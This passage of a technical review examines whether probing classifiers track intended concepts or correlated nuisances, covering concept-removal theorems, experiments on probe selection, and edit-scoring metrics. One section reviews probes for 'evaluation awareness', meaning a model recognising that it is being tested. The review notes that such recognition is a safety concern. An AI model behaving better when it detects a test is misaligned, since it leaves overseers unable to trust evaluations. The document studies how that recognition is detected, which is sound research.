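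A balanced test set makes the same accuracy more informative. With *r* = 0.5, the formula reduces to 2*a* − 1, so an accuracy of 97% guarantees at least 94% on the conflict cases instead of 70%. Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can measure accuracy on the conflict cases directly, so the formula is most useful for reading published results that give only the overall figure.

### Why perfect accuracy is not enough

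A probe with 100% accuracy gets every conflict case in the test set right, whatever the nuisance. It may still respond to the nuisance, as Klein shows with a short construction. Let *T* be the target concept and *N* the nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and compare the scores *T* and *T* + *αN*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.5 and grammatical number as the example, the scores are:

| Subject | Other noun | Score *T* | Score *T* + 0.5*N* |
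|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 0 | 0 |
| singular | plural | 0 | 0.5 |
| plural | singular | 1 | 1 |
| plural | plural | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores are higher for every plural subject than for any singular one, so a cut-off of 0.75 on either score classifies all four cases correctly. Klein states the result in terms of AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 1 for both scores. But changing only the other noun from plural to singular lowers the mixed score by 0.5 and leaves the clean score unchanged.

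An oracle probe outputs probabilities, so a shift of this kind matters even when the predicted class stays the same. Suppose a probe subtracts 0.75 from the mixed score, multiplies the result by 4, and applies the logistic function to get the probability that the subject is plural. For a plural subject, this probability is 95% if the other noun is plural and 73% if it is singular. An edit that changed only the other noun would therefore shift the probability by 22 percentage points and seem to have affected the subject's number.

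Cross-entropy takes these probabilities into account, but on correlated data it can be lower for the wrong probe. If the two nouns agree in 90% of the sentences, and a clean probe has the same multiplier, 4, and a cut-off at 0.5, the average cross-entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.127 for the clean probe and 0.075 for the mixed one. The mixed probe gives a higher probability to the correct label when the nouns agree, which outweighs the lower probability it gives in the other 10% of cases. When the nouns agree only half the time, the clean probe has the lower cross-entropy, at 0.127 compared with 0.181 for the mixed one.

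A larger multiplier could lower the clean probe's cross-entropy, so the example doesn't prove that training would end with the mixed probe. Proving that would require an argument about what training converges to.

### A theorem about the probe that training prefers

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that a linear probe can end up using a nuisance even when it gains no accuracy from it. They choose conditions that ought to favour a clean probe:

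- The activation splits neatly into one set of numbers that depends on the concept and another that depends on the nuisance, and probe training doesn't change either.
- The concept's numbers are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
- Training chooses the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

The last condition is also relevant to ordinary logistic training. When a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, this training approaches the largest-margin boundary under mild assumptions, if it runs long enough.

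The theorem also needs a correlation, but only among the examples nearest to the boundary of the best clean probe. If the nuisance's numbers are enough to separate the classes among those examples, then the probe with the largest margin gives the nuisance some weight. (The proof also assumes that the activations are centred on zero.)

The proof starts from the clean probe and tilts its boundary slightly towards the nuisance. An invented example shows why this helps. Each activation has two numbers, one for the subject and one for the other noun, with positive values for plural. The examples nearest the boundary are (1, 0.5), where both nouns are plural, and (−1, −0.5), where both are singular. In the conflict cases the subject's signal is stronger, as in (−2, 0.5) for "the boy with the keys".

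The clean probe uses only the number for the subject and has a margin of 1. Tilting the boundary by an angle *θ* changes the margin to

cos *θ* + 0.5 sin *θ*

At small angles, the cosine stays close to 1 while the sine grows in proportion to the angle, so the margin increases at first, reaching about 1.12 at 27 degrees. The conflict cases move closer to the boundary, but they started far enough away to stay on the correct side, at a distance of about 1.57. The trained probe gives the other noun half as much weight as the subject and, like the clean probe, classifies every example correctly.

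Kumar and colleagues also show that when INLP uses such a probe to remove a concept, it can change other signals too. Subtracting the component along the tilted direction turns (−1, −0.5) into (0, 0), which removes the other noun's signal along with the subject's. The same step turns the conflict case (−2, 0.5) into (−0.6, 1.2), which leaves some of the subject's signal and more than doubles the signal for "keys". The two numbers are now mixed, and further rounds of INLP can't undo the damage.

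The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only linear probes, and it shows only that the nuisance gets a nonzero weight, which could be negligible. When a single number encodes the concept, Kumar and colleagues prove that the condition on the nearest examples is necessary as well as sufficient, so if the condition fails, a linear probe trained this way gives the nuisance no weight. The condition could easily fail in practice, because sentences like the one about the boy and his keys may well be harder for BERT than others, and conflict cases would then lie near the boundary too.

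### What happened without the theorem's assumptions

Kumar and colleagues then ran experiments with ordinary training on three real datasets and one artificial one, each pairing a task with a concept to remove. In the first real dataset, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". In the second, the task was to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the third, the task was to tell whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the concept was the author's race. In the artificial dataset, the task was to tell whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept was sentence length. They varied how often the task label and the concept agreed, which corresponds to *r* above, from 50% upward.

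In this set-up, the task is the nuisance for the probe. The task model was trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, such as sentences with no negation words, to obtain activations without the concept. A probe then trained for the missing concept had an accuracy of about 50% when task and concept agreed half the time, and its accuracy rose as they agreed more often. The conflict-case formula predicts this pattern for a probe that reads only the nuisance.

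When the concept was present in the artificial dataset's activations, the probe was about 94.5% accurate with no correlation between the concept and the task. As that correlation increased, the probe became more accurate but also relied more on the task's features. Anyone choosing the probe with the highest held-out accuracy on its own data would have chosen the one that relied most on those features.

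Kumar and colleagues measured this reliance with a "spuriousness score". They divided the probe's accuracy on the rarer combinations, which are the conflict cases, by the accuracy on the same cases of a clean probe, trained on data in which the nuisance has only one value. The score is the distance of this ratio from 1. If a probe gets 70% of the conflict cases right and a clean one gets 95%, the score is 0.26. On the artificial data, they could also measure reliance by changing sentence length and observing the task model's output, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.83.

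The tests of INLP began with task models that did not use the concept, so removing it should not have affected them. On the artificial data, removal eventually reduced task accuracy to 50% at every level of agreement, sooner at higher levels. On the contradiction task, it did the same at every level except 50% agreement. Accuracy on both Twitter tasks fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

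Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On the artificial data with 80% agreement, when removal stopped as task accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the model's output probability by about 25 percentage points. The model depended on length more than it had before the removal.

According to the theorem, repeated removal can shrink the whole activation to zero, but on the real datasets the activations only became smaller. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the activations contained other features that INLP did not remove because they were unrelated to the concept.

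These results also weaken a common reading of removal experiments. Elazar and colleagues took a fall in BERT's performance after INLP as evidence that BERT used the removed concept, but here performance fell in models that had not used it. Such a fall is hard to interpret without a check for collateral damage, like the one Elazar and colleagues made by restoring the removed label.

A probe's accuracy after removal can be just as ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues also studied adversarial removal, which trains the task model so that a probe for the concept fails. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the task and concept agree, not at 50%. A model that had completely lost the concept would give this result, because the probe could still use the task's features, but a model that had kept part of the concept could give it too.

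### How later work has changed the picture

Canby and colleagues decorrelated their oracle probes' training data because of this work, but they doubt that its results count against causal probing in general. One of their objections is that the failures had appeared only when researchers tried to remove a concept so thoroughly that fine-tuning could not make a model use it again, whereas researchers use causal probing to study a model as it is.

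This objection applies only partly to the work of Kumar and colleagues. In their main INLP experiments, they kept the task model frozen during removal. They retrained its last step only in a supplementary version, which gave similar results. But they had already fine-tuned the model on a single task, so their results may not carry over to an off-the-shelf BERT predicting a masked word.

Canby and colleagues also object that earlier critics had tested only linear removal methods, not counterfactual or nonlinear edits. This is a fair description of the edits tested by Kumar and colleagues, who conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways. Their experiments can't establish that. The theorem is only a reason to be suspicious of an MLP oracle probe.

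Klein's results support the older paper's central warning on larger models, since linear probes with statistically equivalent accuracy differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to a nuisance variable. But the word "unreliable" in the older paper's title is too sweeping, because training on decorrelated data removed most of the consistent effect. The older paper's proof and its most damaging results depend on correlated data, and researchers can often reduce that correlation.

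### What decorrelated training leaves open

Decorrelating the training data gives researchers much better reason to trust high accuracy with respect to the nuisance they balanced, because reading that nuisance no longer helps a probe guess the target.

But researchers can balance only the features they have thought of and labelled. Making the subject's number independent of the other noun's number doesn't balance the words before the subject. "This" comes before singular nouns and "these" before plural ones. If the activation at the gap carries a trace of "this", a probe can use it to predict "singular" without using BERT's encoding of the subject. English grammar doesn't allow "this boys", so sentences with "this" before the subject contain no conflict cases. In those sentences *r* is 1, and even perfect accuracy can't show whether the probe uses the noun or the word before it.

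Dropping sentences to balance one pair of features can also strengthen the correlation between the target and a third feature that nobody labelled. A probe trained on the balanced data might then give that feature more weight.

Balancing a nuisance doesn't guarantee that a probe ignores it. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues depends on which examples lie nearest to the boundary, not on how many there are of each kind. When the concept and the nuisance are strongly correlated, they agree in most examples, so they probably agree in the nearest ones too. Balancing makes this less likely, but a small balanced sample can still be unbalanced near the boundary.

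Balancing also doesn't remove any overlap between the target's and the nuisance's directions in the activations. Klein tested the effect of this overlap alone using artificial 256-dimensional vectors, in which the target and the nuisance each added a fixed direction to random noise. With no correlation between target and nuisance in the training data, increasing the overlap raised the probes' response to the nuisance by 83% to 87% of the distance between the target's two classes. AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, changed by at most 0.03. This shows that a probe can respond strongly to a balanced nuisance with almost no change in AUROC, though the vectors were much noisier than real activations and Klein offers them only as an illustration.

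## Testing whether a probe follows the intended concept or a correlated one

If a concept and a nuisance nearly always change together, a probe can follow either one and give mostly the same answers. To find out which one it follows, researchers have to separate the two. They can use examples in which the concept and the nuisance already disagree, or rewrite text so that only one of them changes. They can also test the probe on text from another source, where the correlation may be different.

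### Tests that need only labels

The simplest test is accuracy on conflict cases. For the subject's number, these are sentences with openings such as "The boy with the keys" or "The boys with the key". The test needs labels for the nuisance and enough conflict cases to give a stable result. If a probe gets 90 out of 100 right, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Canby and colleagues' test set has about 15,000 conflict cases, which would reduce the margin to half a point. The two kinds of conflict need separate figures, because a probe that leans towards "singular" will do well on "boy with the keys" and badly on "boys with the key". Accuracy on ordinary cases still matters because, as Klein points out, a score that reverses the nuisance gets every conflict case right.

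When conflict cases are rare, researchers can make them. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this with linear probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier. Horses in photographs often stand in fields, so a probe can do well on "horse" by detecting grass. The researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the object. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Another kind of probe, trained to respond at the object's position in the image, scored only 63% on the original images but 59% on the altered ones. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the original images would have picked the standard probes, which did worse on the conflict cases. However, part of the fall may have occurred because ResNet50 does not properly encode a horse pasted onto a random background.

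Another experiment in the same paper used unaltered images. The researchers trained a probe for an object, then trained a new probe using images the first had wrongly accepted as the positive examples. Although the new probes had no examples of the objects to learn from, they detected them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a probe can be highly accurate while relying entirely on spurious correlations. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the original probe selected the images and they may share real features of the object. For example, a probe for horses might accept images of cows, which also have four legs.

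A probe can get every conflict case right and still respond to the nuisance, as the mixed score in the previous section does. Comparing examples with the same target value reveals this dependence. Among sentences with a plural subject, for instance, a clean score should be no higher when the other noun is plural than when it is singular. For pairs of examples that share a target value but where only one has the nuisance, Klein estimates how often that one scores higher. A result of 50% means no dependence, and Klein averages the distance from 50% over the two target values.

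This test needs examples of all four combinations of good or bad service with good or bad food. A probe can fail it even while measuring the intended concept. Within the "good service" group, restaurants with good food may also have better service than the others, so a probe that correctly measured the strength of the reviewer's opinion of the service would give them higher scores.

### Tests that rewrite the text

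Rewriting avoids this problem by comparing each text with a changed version of itself. To test the probe for the subject's number, a researcher would change "keys" to "key", run BERT on both sentences and compare the scores. Klein divides the average change by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A shift of 100% means that changing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target class would. Increases and decreases can cancel out, so Klein also reports the average absolute change.

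Almost any rewrite will move the score a little. Placebo edits, which change neither concept, show how much movement to expect. In the running example, "keys" could become "coins". If this moves the score as much as changing "keys" to "key", the test gives no evidence that the probe follows the other noun's number. The comparison is fair only if the placebo alters the text about as much as the real edit does.

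Changing "boy" to "boys" tests whether the probe responds to the subject at all, but a probe that responds to both nouns can also pass.

Three artificial scores show how the tests differ. As before, *T* is the target and *N* the nuisance, each 0 or 1. The values follow from the definitions. For the overall AUROC, *T* and *N* agree in 90% of the examples.

| Score | Overall AUROC | AUROC on conflict cases | Dependence with target fixed (0 to 0.5) | Shift from nuisance edit | Shift from target edit |
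|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| *T* + 0.5*N* | 1.00 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| *T* + 2*N* | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 200% | 100% |

The score *T* + 2*N* gives the nuisance twice the weight of the target and ranks every conflict case in the wrong order, but its overall AUROC is still 0.99. The target edit gives the same result for all three scores, so only the nuisance edit shows how much each depends on *N*.

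A clear response to a nuisance edit doesn't prove that the probe is flawed. The word "keys" may influence BERT's encoding of the subject's number, in which case the ideal oracle would respond to the edit too. One can check by training a second probe on the same layer with different data. If the second probe is just as accurate but responds much less, the response probably came from the first probe and not from BERT.

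### Klein's comparison of equally accurate probes

Klein applied these tests to four pairs of concepts:

- the opinion of the service in restaurant reviews, with the opinion of the food as the nuisance
- the occupation in biographies of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the nuisance
- the sentiment of Amazon reviews, with negation as the nuisance
- the sentiment of Amazon reviews, with first-person reference as the nuisance.

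For each pair, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and another 70 on Gemma-2-9B. Each set of 70 came from applying ten versions of three common training methods at seven layers. Klein fitted every probe on three samples of 2,000 texts, in which the target and the nuisance agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

The important comparison is between probes that are equally accurate. Klein counts a probe as tied with the best if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lies within 0.01 of zero. These are the results for 90% agreement:

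| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Probes tied with the best | Shift from nuisance edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 54–83% |
| | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 25–63% |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 9–42% |
| | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 11–33% |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 3–12% |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 2–11% |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 11–22% |
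| | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 6–25% |

Placebo edits typically moved the scores by 1% to 6%. The occupation probes are perhaps the most worrying, because their AUROC was almost perfect, yet changing only the person's gender moved one probe's score by 9% and another's by 42%. These two probes were tied on accuracy, so a researcher could not have used it to choose between them.

On Qwen, service probes whose overall AUROC was within 0.01 of the best had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.69 on conflict cases. A value below 0.5 means the probe ranked these reviews by food more often than by service.

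Klein also checked whether more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance. Across the eight combinations of model and concept pair, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. It was clearly negative in five of them but positive for gender on both models, so accuracy gives some indication of sensitivity but isn't a reliable guide. Accuracy better predicted performance on conflict cases, with rank correlations from +0.35 to +0.87. Many of the probes are close variants of one another, so all these figures are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent probes.

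Edits to the target did not help identify the bad probes. When Klein used rewrites of the service opinion, every service probe with nearly the best accuracy responded strongly, shifting by 84% to 119%. The same probes varied much more in their responses to food edits, from −10% to 89%.

Probes responded more to the nuisance when it was more strongly correlated with the intended concept in the training data. On the biographies, probes on Qwen with nearly the best AUROC shifted by 9% to 42% at 90% agreement, by 1% to 14% at 70%, and by 5% or less in either direction at 50%. The language model was the same each time, so its encoding of gender and occupation can't explain the difference.

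### Choosing a better probe without rewriting text

Researchers who can't decorrelate their training data may still be able to pick a better probe. Klein compared two ways of choosing one: the usual method, which takes the probe with the highest AUROC on development data, and a method that takes the probe with the highest AUROC on the conflict cases in that data. Selecting on conflict cases requires labels for the nuisance but no rewritten text. On Qwen at 90% agreement, it reduced the shift caused by nuisance edits from 69% to 54% for service, from 22% to 13% for occupation and from 17% to 11% for first-person reference. The shift stayed at 4% for negation, where there was little room to improve. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 in any of the four settings.

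The shifts fell further, to 34% for service and 3% for occupation, when the candidates included probes trained after Klein had removed the nuisance direction from the activations. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.007. These losses overstate the harm, because Klein measured AUROC on data with the same 90% agreement, where using the nuisance helps a probe. But the service probe would still be a poor reference for judging an edit, because it moves a third of the way between the classes when only the food changes.

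The drop in AUROC can also be much larger. In an appendix, Klein tested probes for toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. For probes that read only the last token, choosing by conflict cases lowered the shift from 67% to 9% but reduced AUROC by 0.156.

### How far Klein's results can be trusted

The quality of the nuisance edits depends on the rewriting. Crowd workers wrote the restaurant edits. For the others, Klein used the language model gpt-oss-120b to write the edits and also to serve as one of the two judges that had to accept them. The other judge, a Qwen model, was much stricter.

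For the restaurant reviews, Klein compared the judges with human labels. Of the pairs that both judges accepted, 94% were correct by those labels, compared with 83% of all the pairs they judged. But the filter also removed half of the correct pairs and left only 86 food edits for the main results. Klein had no human labels for the other settings, so the main check was to plant errors in accepted rewrites. Both judges accepted at most 8% of reversed opinions, but between 52% and 88% of minor factual changes.

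Klein's choice of which rewrites to keep hardly affected the ranking of the probes, but it did affect the size of the shift for the restaurant reviews. Across both models, probes with nearly the best accuracy shifted by 41% to 115% on all the human rewrites and by 26% to 89% on the accepted ones. The comparison between probes is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The study is a preprint and covers only linear probes on two models. Most of its probes read an average over all the tokens in a text, though a check on Qwen using only the last token gave a similar pattern. An oracle probe is often an MLP that reads a single position, and it might do better or worse than these probes. Klein also tested one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that passed could still follow another concept.

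### Testing against several concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested more concepts together. They generated sentences from a set of grammar rules, labelled them for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly pairs of values were correlated. Each of their linear probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B detected its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others.

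That check is useful when nobody knows which concept might interfere, but it uses only the predicted classes. With a cut-off of 0.75, the mixed score *T* + 0.5*N* predicts *T* perfectly. If *T* and *N* are independent in the test data, its predictions are at chance on *N*, so the probe passes. The test with the target fixed would detect the influence of *N* because it uses the scores.

Mueller and colleagues also measured how closely each probe's score followed its own concept as they increased the correlation between positive sentiment and the subject of science. The results were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. The team suggests that researchers using the best method may not need to worry about a correlated concept unless the correlation is nearly complete. This is too optimistic for an oracle probe. Klein's 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, and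 service probes on Qwen with nearly the best accuracy still shifted by 15% to 54% when only the food changed. These shifts are compatible with Mueller's steady results because a score can include some of a nuisance concept and still follow its target closely. If the target *T* and the nuisance *N* are balanced and independent, the correlation between *T* + 0.15*N* and *T* is 0.99.

Even when features each follow a single concept, editing one can change other concepts. Mueller and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that turn an activation into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Most features followed only one concept, but increasing the feature that best matched a concept often changed other concepts too. For one common type of autoencoder on Pythia-70M, the effect on the intended concept averaged only 29% of the combined effect on the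 unrelated ones. The best type reached 84%. The researchers measured these effects with probes on the final layer, so if a probe also responded to a correlated property, a change in that property would have looked like a side effect of the edit.

### When rewriting can't separate the concepts

Some concepts are too closely tied for a clean rewrite. Many words have only one part of speech, so changing the part of speech means changing the word. A probe for nouns could then work by recognising individual words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, approach this by reversing the usual direction of probing. Their "encoding probe" predicts the activation from known features of the text, as follows:

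1. Fit a regression that predicts the numbers in the activation from all the features, including word vectors and grammatical labels.
2. Measure the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to explain.
3. Remove the grammatical features, fit the regression again, and see how much that share increases.

In BERT, removing the grammatical features had an effect, although removing the word vectors had a larger one. This is evidence that BERT's activations contain grammatical information beyond what the word vectors capture, because removing the grammatical features would have had no effect if the word vectors already accounted for everything those features explain. However, the grammatical features included each word's position and the length of the sentence, so some of the effect may have little to do with grammar.

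The method can also show that a concept makes up very little of an activation even though a probe can decode it. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, Shen and colleagues could still decode speech sounds with an ordinary probe, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the activations. For an oracle probe, the method helps establish whether the activations contain separate information about the target. It can't show whether a particular probe reads that information, because it doesn't test the probe itself. Its regression is also linear and can account only for the features that researchers include.

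### Moving a probe to new sources and prompt formats

A probe that relies on a quirk of its training source should do worse on text from other sources. Testing this requires only a second labelled source, and it can reveal reliance on a correlated feature that nobody has identified. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as a change in how the language model encodes the concept. And if the new source has the same correlation as the old one, a faulty probe will still pass the test.

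A probe for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that a prompt is part of a test and not an ordinary request, can easily follow a correlated feature instead. Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the average difference between activations in testing and deployment contexts, and compared them with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. But according to *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), the same study found that test prompts were usually longer and more structured, so a probe could follow the format of the prompts.

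Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated evaluation context from prompt format on Llama-3.1-8B. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with casual user messages. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: user requests that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and casual test prompts taken from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often two probes classified each group as an evaluation.

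| Training data | Tests in benchmark format | Tests in casual format | Requests in casual format | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was nearly perfect when format and context agreed. When they conflicted, it correctly classified none of the casual tests and 5.5% of the reformatted requests. If each group had the same number of examples, its overall accuracy would be 51%. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths in the training contrast. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark template had almost no effect, so the probe was following the template.

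Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept. The evidence for this is much weaker. The probe's test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the datasets instead. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, although such a line gives a model little reason to think that anyone is testing it. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as deployment. Those prompts come from tests, but Llama may not have recognised them as tests, and the labels record only where a prompt came from.

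The wording of the training prompts can change what a probe measures. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical task texts in six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, giving 36 possible contrasts. Two probe directions trained with the same framings but different tasks were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while directions trained with different framings had an average cosine of 0.37.

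This also affected a conclusion about whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël kept one evaluation framing and changed only the deployment framing, and the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5 ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Four models are very few for estimating a correlation, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

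In a standard set of 400 prompts used in this line of research, the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier based only on which words occurred in each prompt reached an AUROC of 0.993, with "choice" and "choices" among the most useful words. A probe can therefore score highly on this set without detecting whether the model recognizes a test.

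To see how high a meaningless probe could score, Noël took the training pairs from an earlier study by Manek and randomly reversed the labels within each pair. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to probes computed from averages. Across four models and two prompt layouts, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. The scoring method takes the best layer and treats an AUROC below 0.5 as equally good evidence as one the same distance above it, which gives a random direction many chances to score well.

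Some earlier results failed Noël's checks, but one passed the correction for choosing the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the score rises with model size. After Noël's correction, the correlation across 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not run the reversed-label control, which is a stronger check, on those models.

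*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) trained probes on 16 pairs of better-matched prompts, with contrasting phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". It then tested them on real conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark, neither used in training. In each of six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, but it fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. The conversations also differed from the benchmark questions in subject and format, so the positive results don't show that the probes detected whether the model recognized a test.

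A stronger test would combine the two designs. Researchers could train the probe on matched pairs in many wordings, then test it on casual evaluation prompts and on user requests in benchmark format, all from sources it hasn't seen. To tell whether the probe tracks test recognition or the prompt's origin, they would also need independent evidence of which prompts the model treated as tests.

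## Scoring an edit with oracle probes

To score an edit, Canby and colleagues compare the target probe's probabilities after the edit with those that a perfect edit would produce. For an off-target concept, they compare the probe's probabilities before and after the edit.

### The formulas

Both comparisons need a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Canby and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

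*δ(p, q)* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

The distance runs from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when no value has a nonzero probability in both. For a concept with two values, it equals the size of the change in either probability. For example, a change from 0.80 singular and 0.20 plural to 0.50 each gives a distance of 0.30.

A perfect counterfactual edit towards "plural" would make the target probe output 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Completeness measures how close the edit came:

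*C* = 1 − *δ*(output after the edit, ideal output)

Because the ideal output puts all the probability on the intended value, completeness equals the probability that the probe assigns to that value. If the probe for the subject's number outputs 0.90 for plural after an edit towards plural, completeness is 0.90. When a concept has more than two values, Canby and colleagues edit towards each alternative in turn and average the results.

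The ideal output after a removal is an even split, with 1/*k* for each of the *k* values. Even a probe that is certain of one value is only 1 − 1/*k* away from an even split, so the distance needs rescaling to make the score run from 0 to 1:

*C* = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × *δ*(output after the edit, even split)

Suppose a removal leaves the probe at 0.70 for singular and 0.30 for plural. The distance is 0.20 and the factor for two values is 2, so completeness is 0.60.

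Selectivity compares the off-target probe's outputs before and after the edit:

*S* = 1 − *δ*(output after, output before) / *m*

*m* = max(1 − min *P*, max *P*)

Here *P* is the probe's output before the edit, and *m* is the furthest that output could have moved, which is the distance if all the probability had shifted to the least probable value. The second term in *m* is redundant, because the largest and smallest probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose the probe for the grammatical number of "keys" gives plural 0.80 before the edit and 0.50 after it. The distance is 0.30 and *m* is 0.80, so selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625.

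Selectivity falls whichever way the probability moves. If the edit had raised the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 1, selectivity would still have fallen to 0.75. Because the change is divided by *m*, the same change lowers selectivity more when the probe's original prediction was less certain. A fall from 0.98 to 0.68 gives a selectivity of 0.69, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 gives only 0.40.

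Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

With a completeness of 0.90 and a selectivity of 0.625, reliability, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is 1.125 / 1.525, or about 0.74. Their ordinary average is 0.76. The two averages differ much more when one score is very low. For scores of 1 and 0.04, the ordinary average is 0.52 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

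The reliability figures Canby and colleagues report are harmonic means of average completeness and average selectivity, which can hide failures on individual sentences. For example, an edit could do nothing to half of the sentences and, in the other half, change the target perfectly but reverse the off-target concept. Both averages would be 0.5, so reliability would be 0.5, even though the edit failed on every sentence. Computing reliability for each sentence and then averaging would give 0.

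### Doing nothing and destroying everything

Canby and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that an edit that does nothing would get a low score, even though it is perfectly selective. An edit that destroys everything in the activation should also get a low score. The table shows what the formulas give for both edits, assuming that each probe outputs 0.98 for the correct value before the edit and 0.50 for each value after the activation is wiped.

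| Edit | Goal | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Counterfactual | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Do nothing | Removal | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Wipe everything | Counterfactual | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Wipe everything | Removal | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The harmonic mean penalises an edit that does nothing but gives a surprisingly high score to one that wipes everything. Selectivity reaches 0 only if the off-target probe puts all its probability on the wrong value, and wiping the activation lowers selectivity only about halfway to 0.

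A cruder method does even better on counterfactual edits. It uses one activation from a sentence with a plural subject and a singular other noun, and another from a sentence in which both are singular. It replaces every activation in the test set with whichever of the two has the intended subject number, which discards everything about the original sentence. If the probes are accurate and confident, completeness is close to 1. The other noun is singular in 81.5% of the relevant test sentences, and in those the off-target probe's output hardly changes. Average selectivity is therefore about 0.82 and reliability about 0.90. Averaging selectivity separately for sentences with singular and plural other nouns, and taking the mean, would lower selectivity to 0.50 and reliability to 0.67.

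An edit that changes nothing can also score well if the target probe is unsure. If the probe assigns the correct value a probability of only 0.80 before the edit, such an edit has a completeness of 0.40 as a removal and a reliability of 0.57. A reliability of 0.6 therefore means little unless the reader knows what these trivial edits would score with the same probes and sentences.

### Varying the strength of the edit

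Most editing methods have a strength setting. For an adversarial edit, it is the limit on how far each number in the activation may move, and for INLP, it is the number of directions removed. Any method does almost nothing at very low strength and nearly destroys the activation at very high strength. Canby and colleagues found that greater strength generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity.

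Comparing two methods at one strength each would be arbitrary, since one may have a stronger setting than the other. Canby and colleagues tried 29 limits for the adversarial edits, from 0.005 to 5, and removed between 0 and 40 directions for the removal methods. They then compared the methods at their most reliable settings. Khorasani and colleagues tried only three limits for the adversarial edits (0.5, 1 and 10). In that comparison, an edit that works best at 0.1 or 3 would look worse than it is.

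The probes must stay the same throughout the sweep, or the scores at different strengths won't be comparable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study of clinical recordings in which researchers trained target and off-target probes on unedited data, then kept them fixed while making the edit progressively stronger.

When researchers try many settings and keep the best, part of its score may be luck. This hardly matters with tens of thousands of test sentences, but many experiments have only a few hundred. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, deals with this by choosing the strength on one set of examples and testing it on another, with no second attempt if it fails. The study is about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it flatter users less. Raj used four language models and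 seven behaviours, and measured the effects from the models' answers, without using oracle probes.

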